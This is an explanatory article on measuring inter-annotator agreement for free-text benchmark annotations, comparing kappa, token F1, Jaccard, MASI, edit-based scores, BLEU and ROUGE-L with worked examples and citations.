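# Measuring annotator agreement on free-text benchmark annotations with word-overlap scores

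## Why free-text annotations need their own measures of agreement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with stored answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Each task, such as a question about a passage or a document to summarise, is an item. Annotators are the people who write, mark or label the answers. The reference answer is the human answer stored for an item, against which researchers score a system's output. Bad reference answers make every score computed from them unreliable, so benchmark builders usually publish some evidence that theirs are sound. A common form of evidence is inter-annotator agreement, the degree to which annotators working independently on the same items give the same answers. Standard coefficients of agreement for answers chosen from a short list have existed since the middle of the twentieth century. They do not work well for free text, where builders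 often report how many words the annotators' answers share.

Measuring agreement takes at least two people per item, which costs money, so many builders pay for it on only part of the data. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a reading-comprehension benchmark of 107,785 question-answer pairs on Wikipedia articles. Its builders collected at least two additional answers per question, but only for the fifth of the articles set aside for development and testing. Agreement can also determine the answer key. The exam questions in *UrduMMLU* (2026), a test of Urdu language understanding, came without a key, so the builders gave each question to two annotators who knew the subject. They kept the 14,459 questions, out of 17,565, on which both annotators chose the same valid answer and neither raised a doubt.

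### Agreement is not correctness

Two annotators can agree and both be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a benchmark of short factual questions that still contained errors after two annotators had agreed on every answer. One hired annotator wrote each question and its answer, a second answered without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions whose answers matched. A third annotator then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and matched the stored answer 94.4% of the time. When the researchers inspected the remaining 5.6%, they found that half were grading errors or mistakes by the third annotator. The other half were real faults, such as ambiguous questions or websites that contradicted each other, so OpenAI estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. This check could only find faults where the third annotator disagreed, so it would have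 missed an error that all three annotators had taken from the same web page.

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) rechecked SimpleQA questions against their sources for *SimpleQA Verified*. Of the 1,218 questions left after their earlier filters, they dropped 145 (about 12%) because the question was ambiguous or they could not reconcile its sources, and they corrected others. The 12% can't be taken as the error rate for all of SimpleQA, because they had preferred to keep questions that leading models got wrong, and a model can be marked wrong because the reference answer is wrong. Still, many faults remained after two people had agreed on every answer.

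Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, distinguish reliability, meaning that annotators apply the instructions consistently, from validity, meaning that the resulting data capture the truth. Agreement is evidence of reliability. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, a review of 591 dataset papers, call reliability necessary for validity but not sufficient. If two annotators contradict each other on a question with one answer, something is certainly wrong with an annotator or the instructions, but something may still be wrong when they agree. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, add that annotators can converge on a reading of the guidelines that whoever wrote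 the guidelines never intended. They describe the usual remedy as checking that annotators agree and then inspecting a sample of the agreed answers.

### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the number of items on which two annotators chose the same category divided by the number of items. Artstein and Poesio work through a case in which two annotators sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information:

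| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **B: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 = 70 items, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.70. Some of that would have happened anyway. If each annotator had labelled at random while keeping to their own proportions, both would have said "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items and "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.54. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

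kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

The numerator is the amount by which the annotators' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The correction matters because chance agreement varies from task to task. Annotators who choose evenly and at random between two categories agree half the time, and with three categories they agree only a third of the time. Uneven category frequencies have a larger effect. If 95% of utterances are statements, random labelling in those proportions gives 90.5% agreement, so two annotators who agree on 90% of utterances have done slightly worse than chance.

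Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to three or more annotators. It averages agreement over all pairs of annotators and estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead and can be computed when some annotations are missing. It can also use a distance function, which measures how different two annotations are as a number.

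Percent agreement and kappa can give very different impressions of the same labels. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, three annotators sorted 100 items in one language into two classes. All three agreed on 84% of the items and the average pair agreed on 89%, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. These figures imply that expected agreement was about 0.85, which happens when roughly 92% of the labels fall in one class. With so few items in the smaller class, the high agreement gave little evidence of whether the annotators could recognise them.

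### What goes wrong with free text

Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* that conventional agreement coefficients need discrete categories and count two labels as agreeing only if they are identical. In free text, nearly every answer is its own category. If two annotators are asked which agency measured an earthquake, and one answers "the USGS" (United States Geological Survey) and the other "USGS", exact matching treats this as just as much of a disagreement as "the USGS" and "NASA".

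Real annotations contain many such pairs. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), annotators highlighted errors in computer-generated texts about basketball. For the same mistake, one could highlight "Boston Celtics" and another "the Boston Celtics", or one could highlight "on the road" and others "the road" or "road". The researchers reconciled these differences by hand and found it slow. Removing articles before the comparison would make the first pair match, but not "on the road" and "road".

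Even careful, expert annotators disagree in this way. *A Study on Agreement in PICO Span Annotations* (2019) examined how annotators mark trial details in medical literature. Agreement on exact boundaries was very low among crowd workers and similarly low among medical experts. The paper attributes this to the wordiness of the passages, which leaves many reasonable places to start and stop.

Exact matching can understate how much annotators agree. *FQuAD* (2020), a French counterpart of SQuAD, took three human answers to each question and scored each against the other two. On the test set, 78.4% matched exactly, while token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, averaged 92.1%. The answers that failed to match exactly therefore still averaged about 63% on token F1, so most of them were near misses, at least in their wording.

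The chance correction also fails, though less visibly. Suppose two annotators each answer 100 questions in their own words and neither gives the same answer twice. Each answer then has a frequency of 1/100 for the person who gave it. An answer that both people gave adds 1/100 × 1/100 to p_e, and an answer that only one gave adds nothing, so p_e cannot exceed 0.01. If 30 of the answers match exactly and the rest match nothing, p_e is 0.003 and kappa is 0.297 / 0.997, or 0.298, which is almost the same as the exact-match rate of 0.30. Partial credit avoids counting every inexact match as complete disagreement, but it makes chance agreement a problem again, since answers to unrelated questions also share words like "the" and "of".

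### Marking words and writing them

"Free text" covers two quite different activities: marking, where annotators highlight words in a text they can all see, and writing, where they compose new words. SQuAD involved both, because crowd workers typed their own questions but had to highlight the answers in the paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues counted easier evaluation as a benefit of using marked answers instead of free-form ones.

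Marked stretches of text are easier because the possibilities are finite. A 100-word passage contains 5,050 unbroken stretches of words, which can all be listed. More usefully, any marking can be treated as a series of decisions about whether each word is inside or outside it. Two annotators' markings of the same passage therefore fit the two-category table above, with words in place of utterances. Braylan and colleagues describe this kind of decomposition for names in text and, with pixels in place of words, for regions of images.

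Annotators who write free text do not sort a shared list of words, as they do when they mark a passage. One may write "heart attack" and the other "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing but have no word in common. With marking, this can happen only if the passage itself makes the same point twice. Klie and colleagues make a similar distinction between labelling and text production, and hold that inter-annotator agreement is usually not applicable to production. That seems right about kappa but too strong about agreement in general, because two people who write the same thing in different words do agree. The difficulty is finding a measure that detects this agreement.

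Some benchmarks need several measures of agreement. In *MAPLE*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had a medical student annotate 152 abstracts of melanoma trials and a second annotator redo 20 of them. The annotators chose relevant sentences, wrote short summaries from them, and marked the phrases that each summary reflected. Agreement on the sentences was 0.80 by kappa. For the summaries it was 0.67 by ROUGE-L, an overlap score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, and for the phrases it was 0.64 by token F1. These figures are on different scales, since the same sentence choices that gave a kappa of 0.80 gave an F1 of 0.85, so they don't show that the annotators agreed best on sentences and worst on phrases.

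### One right answer or several

How much agreement a builder should hope for depends on the task. Braylan and colleagues distinguish objective tasks, where the builder presumes each item has a single best response, from subjective ones, where people may properly differ. High agreement is a goal only for objective tasks. In *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on manipulation and persuasion in teenagers' communication, annotators described in their own words the intention behind a text, its consequences and the reaction to it. Two thoughtful readers can expect different reactions to the same message. A low score there may reflect a real difference between readers, which would be lost if the builder trained the annotators until they all wrote the same thing. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, also warns against treating low agreement as proof of poor data.

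Benchmark builders do not always know which sort of item they have. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 SQuAD questions and classified 6.1% as having either no unique answer or an answer they disputed. One asked for the main goal of criminal punishment.

Many tasks fall in the middle, with the content of the answer fixed and the wording free. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) is about systems that ask a user to clarify an ambiguous query. Two of its authors first labelled 80 queries as clear or ambiguous and disagreed on only four, for a kappa of 0.875. They then independently wrote a clarifying question for each of the 20 ambiguous queries. Word-overlap F1 between the two versions was 0.774, and BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words, was 0.57. A manual review found the same ambiguous entity and the same options in both questions of each pair, phrased differently. The scores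 alone could not have shown this, because an F1 of 0.774 could also come from pairs that shared most of their words but differed in a word that changed the meaning.

### Three uses of the same score

Benchmark papers use overlap scores in three ways, and the answers compared vary with the use. As evidence of reliability, benchmark builders compute the overlap between two annotators' answers to the same item, as with the clarifying questions.

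Benchmark creators can estimate human performance by scoring one annotator's answer against the others, as if a system had produced it, and then report the result alongside the systems' scores. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported 86.8% F1 for humans and 51.0% for their best model, and described the human figure as based on inter-annotator agreement. Their measure of how much people differ in marking an answer therefore also served as the target for models.

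The third use is to choose annotators by comparing candidates' answers with an expert's. For *HeQ* (2025), a Hebrew reading-comprehension benchmark, candidates wrote questions and marked answers in a trial task, and the builders judged, among other things, whether they had marked the right words. *D2VBench* (2026), which tests language models on everyday value dilemmas, required a kappa of about 0.75 against expert labels on 50 samples. When the trial answers are text, an overlap score can replace kappa. People who pass such a test answer like the expert, so they tend to answer like one another too, which raises the agreement the builders later report.

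## How overlap between two texts is scored

An overlap score turns two texts into a number by counting the words, word sequences or positions they share. A pair score is the overlap score of two annotators' answers to one item. Most formulas normalise the texts, split them into tokens (the units being compared, here usually words), match the tokens, and divide by some measure of length. The same two answers can score anywhere from 0 to 0.67 depending only on the formula.

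When Rajpurkar and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same SQuAD questions, most mismatches occurred because one answer included an optional phrase that the other left out, as with "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough".

### Normalising and splitting into tokens

Normalisation removes differences that the builder has decided not to count. The official SQuAD scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, lowercases both answers, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and splits the rest at the spaces. The two answers become "movement of monsoon trough", with four tokens, and "monsoon trough", with two. If the script kept the article, the longer answer would have five tokens and most of the scores below would fall.

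These rules work for most English answers but cause errors on some. The script deletes hyphens without leaving a space, so "second-largest" becomes the single token "secondlargest" and has no tokens in common with "second largest". It also deletes the letter "a" wherever it stands alone, so "vitamin A" becomes "vitamin" and counts as an exact match with an answer of just "vitamin". If two annotators both give a blood group as "A", both answers become empty, and the script returns a perfect exact match but a token F1 of zero.

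Benchmark builders need a rule for empty answers, because annotators sometimes find nothing to write, and when both answers are empty the overlap score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Chu and colleagues counted two empty answers as perfect agreement for their melanoma abstracts. This is reasonable, since both annotators had judged that the information was missing, but it can raise an average considerably. If two annotators both leave half the items empty and score 0.5 on the rest, their average is 0.75.

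Some builders also reduce each word to its lemma, or dictionary form, so that words that differ only in grammar match, such as "troughs" and "trough". But this removes differences in tense and number that may occasionally matter to the answer.

Rules written for English don't carry over to other languages. According to the documentation of micm-nlp's *micm_nlp.evals.metrics.string_f1.string_f1*, another SQuAD-style scoring function, it removes only English articles, so scores in other languages are comparable with one another but not with published English scores. But scores in those other languages don't seem comparable with one another either. The English answers "the treaty" and "treaty" get a token F1 of 1. Their German equivalents, "der Vertrag" and "Vertrag", get 0.67 because the article stays. In Hebrew, the same two answers get 0 because "the" is a prefix attached to the noun, which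 makes them two different tokens.

Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words. A script that splits only at spaces treats a whole Chinese answer as one token and gives no partial credit, so 北京市 ("Beijing Municipality") and 北京 ("Beijing") score 0. Splitting them into characters gives three tokens and two, with two shared, for a token F1 of 0.80. A program that splits Chinese text into words might separate 市 from 北京, which gives 0.67, or keep 北京市 as one word, which gives 0. A score for such a language is hard to interpret unless the builder says how the text was split.

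### Scores that ignore word order

Exact match is 1 if the normalised answers are identical and 0 otherwise, so the monsoon pair scores 0.

Token F1 is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in both answers:

token F1 = (2 × 2) / (4 + 2) ≈ 0.67

Scoring scripts usually compute the same number from precision and recall. If "monsoon trough" is the reference answer, precision is the share of the other answer's tokens that appear in the reference (2/4), and recall is the share of the reference's tokens that appear in the other answer (2/2). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1). Swapping the two answers swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, which suits a comparison between two annotators because neither is the authority.

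Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared distinct tokens by the number of distinct tokens in either answer. The monsoon pair shares two of its four distinct tokens, so it scores 0.50.

F1 and Jaccard contain the same information when no word repeats within an answer. Call the number of shared tokens s and the lengths of the two answers a and b. Then F1 = 2s / (a + b) and J = s / (a + b − s). Since 1 + J = (a + b) / (a + b − s), dividing 2J by 1 + J cancels the common denominator:

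2J / (1 + J) = 2s / (a + b) = F1

The monsoon pair has an F1 of 2 × 0.50 / 1.50 = 0.67. F1 rises whenever Jaccard rises, so the two scores rank pairs of answers in the same order. F1 is higher than Jaccard except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. The gap is largest, about 0.17, when Jaccard is about 0.41.

When averaged over many items, Jaccard similarity and F1 can rank pairs of annotators differently. Suppose one pair agrees completely on half the items and shares no words on the other half, so that both averages are 0.50. Another pair has a Jaccard similarity of 0.45 on every item, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.62. The first pair has the higher average Jaccard but the lower average F1. A reader also can't convert a published average of one score into an average of the other.

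The equation also fails when a text repeats words. The SQuAD script counts repeats, so "New York, New York" has four tokens and scores an F1 of 0.67 against "New York". Jaccard ignores repeats and gives 1.

When F1 compares sets, it is the same as the Dice coefficient, and some papers call it only Dice. *Auto-Features* (2026), a corpus of car adverts in which annotators could accept several links at once, reports Dice overlap, exact match, kappa and Krippendorff's alpha for the same annotations. For alpha, it uses a distance based on MASI, which Passonneau covers in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (2006).

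MASI multiplies Jaccard by a weight that depends on how the two sets relate. The weight is 1 if they are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they share nothing. The longer answer contains "monsoon trough", so the pair scores 0.50 × 2/3 = 0.33. MASI therefore penalizes adding to an answer less than replacing part of it. "Monsoon trough" and "monsoon winds" have a Jaccard similarity of 1/3, so they score 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11. A published distance may differ in the third decimal because NLTK, a widely used language-processing library, rounds the weight of 2/3 to 0.67.

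### Scores that depend on word order

None of these partial-credit scores can tell "from Paris to London" from "from London to Paris". Both answers contain the same four words, so they get a perfect token F1 although they describe opposite journeys. Edit-based scores do notice the difference. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Word edit similarity counts these edits in words and divides by the length of the longer answer:

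word edit similarity = 1 − (edits / length of the longer answer)

The journey pair and the monsoon pair both score 0.50, the first with two substitutions in four words and the second with two deletions in four words.

Taking word order into account does not always help. "Paris and London" and "London and Paris" mean the same thing as a list of cities, but changing one into the other takes two substitutions in three words. Their similarity is therefore 0.33, lower than that of the two opposite journeys.

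Word error rate, which comes from speech recognition, counts the same edits but divides by the length of the reference answer. A lower rate means more agreement. The monsoon pair differs by two edits, so its rate is 0.5 when the four-word "movement of monsoon trough" is the reference and 1.0 when the two-word "monsoon trough" is. The rate can exceed 1 when the reference is much shorter than the other answer. Builders who use it on short answers should say whose answer was the reference, or average the rates from both directions.

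The direction matters much less for transcription, where both annotators produce nearly the same number of words. *ATHAAR* (2026), a dataset of medieval scientific manuscripts in Arabic, reports a word error rate of 11.7% between two annotators' transcriptions of 127 lines, after special characters and extra spaces were removed. The character error rate, which counts edits in characters, was 2.6%. Word error rates are usually higher because a single differing letter makes the whole word count as an error. *Benchmarking Evaluation Metrics for Code-Switching Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) reports average rates of 17.4% for words and 8.2% for characters between four annotators who transcribed speech that mixed languages. The word rate was about twice the character rate, compared with more than four times in *ATHAAR*, which suggests that the speech annotators more often differed by several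 letters or a whole word. This fits the paper's explanation that spelling was not standardised and word choice could vary.

Edit-based scores suit transcription because annotators are trying to produce one particular string. On other tasks, they can penalize small changes of wording that are harmless. *Query-driven Document-level Scientific Evidence Extraction from Biomedical Studies* (2025) reports relatively low edit-based agreement, which it attributes to minor textual changes. Embeddings of the same texts, which are numerical representations meant to capture meaning, had a cosine similarity of 0.95 on one task and 0.90 on another.

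Edits can also be counted in characters for ordinary answers, as Wullschleger and colleagues did with medical annotations. The monsoon pair then scores 0.54 instead of 0.50. Counting characters gives credit for misspellings and different word endings, but also for accidental resemblance. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" (high and low blood pressure) differ by two edits in twelve characters, so their similarity is 0.83, compared with 0 when edits are counted in whole words.

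ROUGE-L, designed for summaries, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For the monsoon pair, that sequence is "monsoon trough", two words long. Dividing two by the length of each answer gives precision and recall, and their harmonic mean is 0.67, the same as token F1. The two scores differ only when the shared words are in a different order. The opposite journeys, for example, have a token F1 of 1 and a ROUGE-L of 0.50. ROUGE-L is symmetric in this form, but some papers report only its recall, which for the monsoon pair is 0.5 or 1.0 depending on which answer is the reference.

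### BLEU, GLEU and short answers

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, calculates the share of word sequences in the candidate text that also appear in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies the result by a penalty if the candidate is shorter than the reference.

BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its parts is zero, and short answers often have no long runs of words in common. If the candidate is "movement of monsoon trough" and the reference is "monsoon trough", two of the candidate's four words match, and so does one of its three two-word runs. None of its longer runs can match because the reference has only two words, so BLEU is zero. Without special handling, even "monsoon trough" compared with itself scores zero, because it contains no run of three or four words.

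Software offers several ways around this. A common one adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of each share for runs longer than one word, which raises the monsoon pair's score from 0 to 0.45. Another stops at runs of two words, and gives 0.41 with the longer answer as the candidate and 0.37 with the shorter one. Because the scores differ so much, a BLEU score for short answers is hard to interpret without knowing the settings. BLEU was also meant for whole collections of text. It adds up the counts from all pairs before dividing, so a collection's BLEU is not the average of its pairs' scores.

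GLEU, a variant that Google researchers devised for single sentences, counts runs of one to four words together and divides the number of matches by the number of runs in whichever text has more. "Movement of monsoon trough" contains ten such runs and "monsoon trough" contains three, all of which match, so the score is 3/10, or 0.30, whichever text is the reference. A different measure, used for grammar correction, is also called GLEU, so the name alone does not identify the formula.

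All these scores for the monsoon pair are as follows:

| Score | Articles removed | Articles kept | Same in both directions? | Affected by word order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | Yes | No |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.50 | 0.40 | Yes | No |
| MASI | 0.33 | 0.27 | Yes | No |
| Word edit similarity | 0.50 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 0.50 or 1.00 | 0.60 or 1.50 | No | Yes |
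| ROUGE-L, F1 form | 0.67 | 0.57 | Yes | Yes |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words, no adjustment | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| GLEU | 0.30 | 0.21 | Yes | Yes |

### Matching marked passages

Annotators who mark words in a shared text also choose a position. If one highlights "trip" in the first sentence and the other highlights the same word in the fifth, they agree perfectly when scored by word but not at all when scored by position. The benchmark's builder has to decide which score suits the task. Position may not matter when annotators are asked what a story mentions, but it does when they are asked for the sentence that proves a claim.

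The usual position-based score for a single pair of markings is intersection over union, which is Jaccard similarity computed on word positions instead of words. Because it compares positions, articles such as "the" normally count. If the two SQuAD annotators marked the same occurrence of the monsoon trough, they shared two of five positions, which gives a score of 0.40.

When annotators mark several passages each, the builder must also decide which markings correspond. James describes the common practice as treating one annotator's markings as predictions and the other's as the reference, and computing F1 over whole markings, with credit only for exact matches. A looser rule counts two markings as a match if their intersection over union reaches a threshold, often 0.5. The monsoon pair scores 0.40 and would fail at that threshold, but it would pass if the builder did not count the article.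 Chu and colleagues avoided much of the problem by computing token F1 only within the sentence that contained the marked phrases.

Tammewar, Cervone and colleagues (2020), in *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives*, show how far such decisions can change the result. Four German-speaking psychology graduates read 239 transcribed personal stories. In each they marked at least three passages that explained why the story was positive or negative for the person telling it. The researchers then scored the same annotations under four rules and averaged F1 over the six pairs of annotators:

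| Credit for partial matches | Position must match | Words compared as | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Written | 0.252 |
| Yes | Yes | Written | 0.320 |
| Yes | No | Written | 0.399 |
| Yes | No | Lemmas | 0.403 |

Tammewar and colleagues present the rules as progressively looser, but the step from 0.252 to 0.320 adds partial credit while also requiring positions to match. The effect of partial credit is clearer when position is ignored and words are compared as written, where it raises the mean by 0.147. Once partial credit is in place, ignoring position adds 0.079, and using lemmas adds only 0.004 more. A large part of the disagreement under exact matching was therefore about where a passage started and stopped. For example, two annotators marked "positive Aufregung" ("positive excitement") and another marked only "Aufregung".

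Their partial-credit formula measures coverage, the share of one marking's tokens that also appear in another. It adds up the coverage over all combinations of the two annotators' markings, divides by the number of markings to get precision and recall, and combines them as F1. When each annotator has only one marking, the result equals token F1, so the monsoon pair again gets 0.67. With several markings, a short one counts as much as a long one.

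Adding up every pair of markings can overcount matches when position is ignored. If both annotators mark the word "trip" twice, each of one annotator's markings matches both of the other's. The formula then counts four matches for two markings and returns a precision of 2, although precision should never exceed 1. The instruction not to mark the same idea twice limits the effect, but the researchers found that annotators did not always follow the related instruction to mark a term's first occurrence.

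Tokenisation also mattered because the software treated punctuation marks as separate tokens. Excluding them reduced the average marking from 1.5 tokens to 1.1 for three of the annotators and from 3 to 2.3 for the fourth. With passages this short, one stray comma can noticeably lower a score.

Tammewar and colleagues judged their scores reasonable by comparing them with scores from an easier task, in which annotators marked mentions of things such as printers in conversations. On that task, the same kind of F1 was 0.39 and 0.46 on two datasets for exact matches, and 0.63 and 0.70 for partial matches. That comparison is more useful than a fixed threshold. James notes that F1 and edit distance have no standard scale of interpretation like the one many papers apply to kappa, because their values depend heavily on the task and on the tolerance for partial matches.

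### Matching lists of answers

Some items call for a list, such as the causes of an accident or the findings in an X-ray. Two annotators' lists may differ in order and length. One-to-one matching pairs each answer with at most one answer from the other list, so a repeated answer can't be counted twice, as it could under the coverage formula.

Wullschleger and colleagues define the score for the two lists in the same form as token F1. It is twice the sum of the matched pairs' scores, divided by the total number of answers in both lists. An unmatched answer adds to the denominator but not to the sum, so an annotator who lists extra answers lowers the score.

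The pairs can be chosen in more than one way. Greedy matching goes through one list and gives each answer the best partner still available. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total. Suppose two annotators list the causes of a car accident, and token F1 scores each possible pair:

| | "wet road" | "uneven surface" |
|---|---|---|
| **"wet road surface"** | 0.80 | 0.40 |
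| **"wet weather"** | 0.50 | 0 |

Greedy matching pairs "wet road surface" with "wet road" for 0.80, which leaves "wet weather" with "uneven surface" for 0. The list score is 2 × 0.80 / 4 = 0.40. The Hungarian algorithm maximizes the sum of the pair scores, so it pairs "wet road surface" with "uneven surface" (0.40) and "wet weather" with "wet road" (0.50). The total is 0.90 and the list score is 0.45. This match is less sensible despite its higher score, since most readers would pair "wet road surface" with "wet road".

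The choice between optimal and greedy matching may matter little in practice. Wullschleger and colleagues give an example with medical terms in which the optimal match averages 0.84 and the greedy one 0.80, but they found no noticeable difference between the two in their experiments. They kept the Hungarian algorithm because it guarantees the highest total and takes negligible extra computing time for lists of a few answers. The result of greedy matching can also depend on the order in which it takes the answers.

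### What "word-level similarity" can mean

"Word-level similarity" has no standard formula. A reported similarity of 0.80 could be a token F1, a Jaccard similarity, or one minus a word error rate. For answers without repeated words, a token F1 of 0.80 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, while a Jaccard similarity of 0.80 corresponds to a token F1 of 0.89.

Similar phrases have the same weakness. *The SAMER Arabic Text Simplification Corpus* (2024), in which annotators rewrote fiction for less advanced readers, reports about 6.8% "word-level mismatches" between annotators at one reading level and 13.2% at the next easier one. The words should be fairly easy to match up, because the rewriting made the texts only 0.3% longer. But the percentages could be of all words or only of the words that the annotators changed. Since simplification leaves most words alone, mismatches on 6.8% of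 all words would mean much weaker agreement than mismatches on 6.8% of the changed words.

*Smart Word Suggestions for Writing Assistance* (2023) gives a full definition of its agreement scores. Ten annotators marked words in each sentence that a writer could improve and suggested replacements. For the marked words, the paper defines agreement as the Jaccard similarity between two annotators' sets of marked words in each sentence, averaged over all sentences and then over all 45 pairs of annotators. For the replacements, it uses the same formula, but only on words that both annotators had marked. Two annotators who rarely marked the same word could therefore still get a high score for their replacements.

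## How token F1 relates to kappa when annotators mark text

When two annotators highlight words in the same passage, each word is a yes-or-no decision, so a builder can compute kappa as well as token F1. Both scores come from the same counts, and kappa approaches F1 as the amount of text neither annotator marked grows. Many builders rely on this result when they report F1 alone, but it doesn't apply to answers annotators write themselves.

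### Two scores from one table

Every word in the passage belongs in one of four cells:

| | B marked it | B left it |
|---|---|---|
| **A marked it** | a | b |
| **A left it** | c | d |

Annotator A marked a + b words, B marked a + c, and they have a in common. Token F1 is therefore:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

This version compares words by position. If A and B each mark 25 words and have 20 in common, then a = 20, b = c = 5, and F1 is 40/50, or 0.80.

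Statisticians call this quantity positive specific agreement. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, interpret it as a conditional probability. In the example, if someone picks one of the 50 marks at random, the chance that the other annotator marked the same word is 0.80. Negative specific agreement, 2d / (2d + b + c), is the equivalent for unmarked words.

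The formula for F1 does not contain d, so the score stays at 0.80 however long the text is. Percent agreement does count d, which can hide disagreement. If d is 1,000, the annotators agree on 99% of the words, but they would also agree on 99% if each had marked five words with none in common.

### Why kappa approaches F1

Write n for the total number of words. Observed agreement is (a + d) / n, and chance agreement is [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n². Putting both into the formula for kappa, multiplying the top and bottom by n² and cancelling terms leaves:

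kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, showed that this approaches F1 as d grows. To see why, divide the top and bottom by d:

kappa = 2(a − bc/d) / [(a + b)(1 + b/d) + (a + c)(1 + c/d)]

When d is very large, bc/d, b/d and c/d are close to zero. What remains is 2a / [(a + b) + (a + c)], which is F1. With a = 20 and b = c = 5, the scores are:

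| Words neither marked (d) | Percent agreement | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Kappa approaches F1 from below. It is always the lower of the two when the annotators overlap but disagree on something.

The size of the gap depends on how much of the text the annotators mark. If both mark the same share p of the words, the formula simplifies to:

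kappa = (F1 − p) / (1 − p)

An annotator who marks a share p of the words at random will, on average, mark a share p of the words the other annotator marked, so the F1 expected by chance is also p. Kappa is F1 with this chance level subtracted and the result rescaled. In the table, the amount subtracted, p, falls from 63% to 19% to 2%.

The same formula works for any yes-or-no label. For *UniSkill* (2026), two authors judged whether sentences from university courses matched professional skills. On 300 pairs, F1 was 0.69 for matches and 0.76 for non-matches, which implies that they labelled about 44% of the pairs as matches. The formula gives (0.69 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.45, the kappa they reported. F1 for matches was far above kappa because they labelled so many pairs as matches.

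### When nobody can count the unmarked units

Hripcsak and Rothschild were interested in tasks where d has no definite value, such as searching the internet or marking phrases. If the unit is a phrase, d is the number of possible phrases that neither annotator marked. Evans (2025) points out in *F-measure* that even a finite document has no true number of such parts, because people divide it differently.

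A 200-word passage contains 20,100 unbroken stretches of words, most of which nobody would think of marking. Suppose two annotators each mark 25 phrases and have 20 in common, which gives an F1 of 0.80. If every stretch counts as a possible phrase, kappa is also 0.80. If only 230 phrases are plausible, kappa is 0.78. The number of possible phrases hardly affects kappa as long as it is much larger than the number of marked phrases, so F1 is a good substitute when kappa can't be calculated exactly.

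Benchmark builders sometimes apply this argument too broadly. *MultiGraSCCo* (2026), a benchmark for removing personal details from text, reports F1 instead of Krippendorff's alpha on the grounds that unmarked examples are very numerous and chance agreement is close to zero. But it counts two markings with the same label as a match if they overlap at all. Two people's markings are more likely to overlap by chance than to match exactly by chance, especially if the markings are long.

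Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, had two annotators mark passages in 50 news articles that could trigger any of nine cognitive biases. They chose token F1 because free marking has no fixed set of negatives. That is true of passages, but they computed F1 on words, and unmarked words are easy to count, so they could also have computed kappa. The scores would probably have been similar. In the final annotations, passages that could trigger hindsight bias cover less than 1% of the text, and those for the illusory truth effect (belief through repetition) cover about 13%. If the two annotators marked similar amounts, kappa would be about 0.33 for hindsight bias, the same as F1, and about 0.56 for illusory truth, where F1 was 0.62.

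### Why the result does not cover written answers

When annotators write their own answers, they have no shared text in which to leave words unmarked. A builder can still compute F1, which needs only the number of words both annotators used and the number only one used. But kappa also needs d, the number of words neither annotator marked, and without a shared text there is no such count, so there is no kappa for F1 to approach.

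Using the whole vocabulary of the language as the stock gives a misleading kappa, because the calculation treats every word in the dictionary as equally likely. With a dictionary of 100,000 words, 20 shared words and five extra words from each annotator, kappa would be 0.80, and chance agreement on the words used would look negligible. But two people who disagree about the cause of an earthquake will probably both write "earthquake", and a calculation with a large d doesn't account for this overlap.

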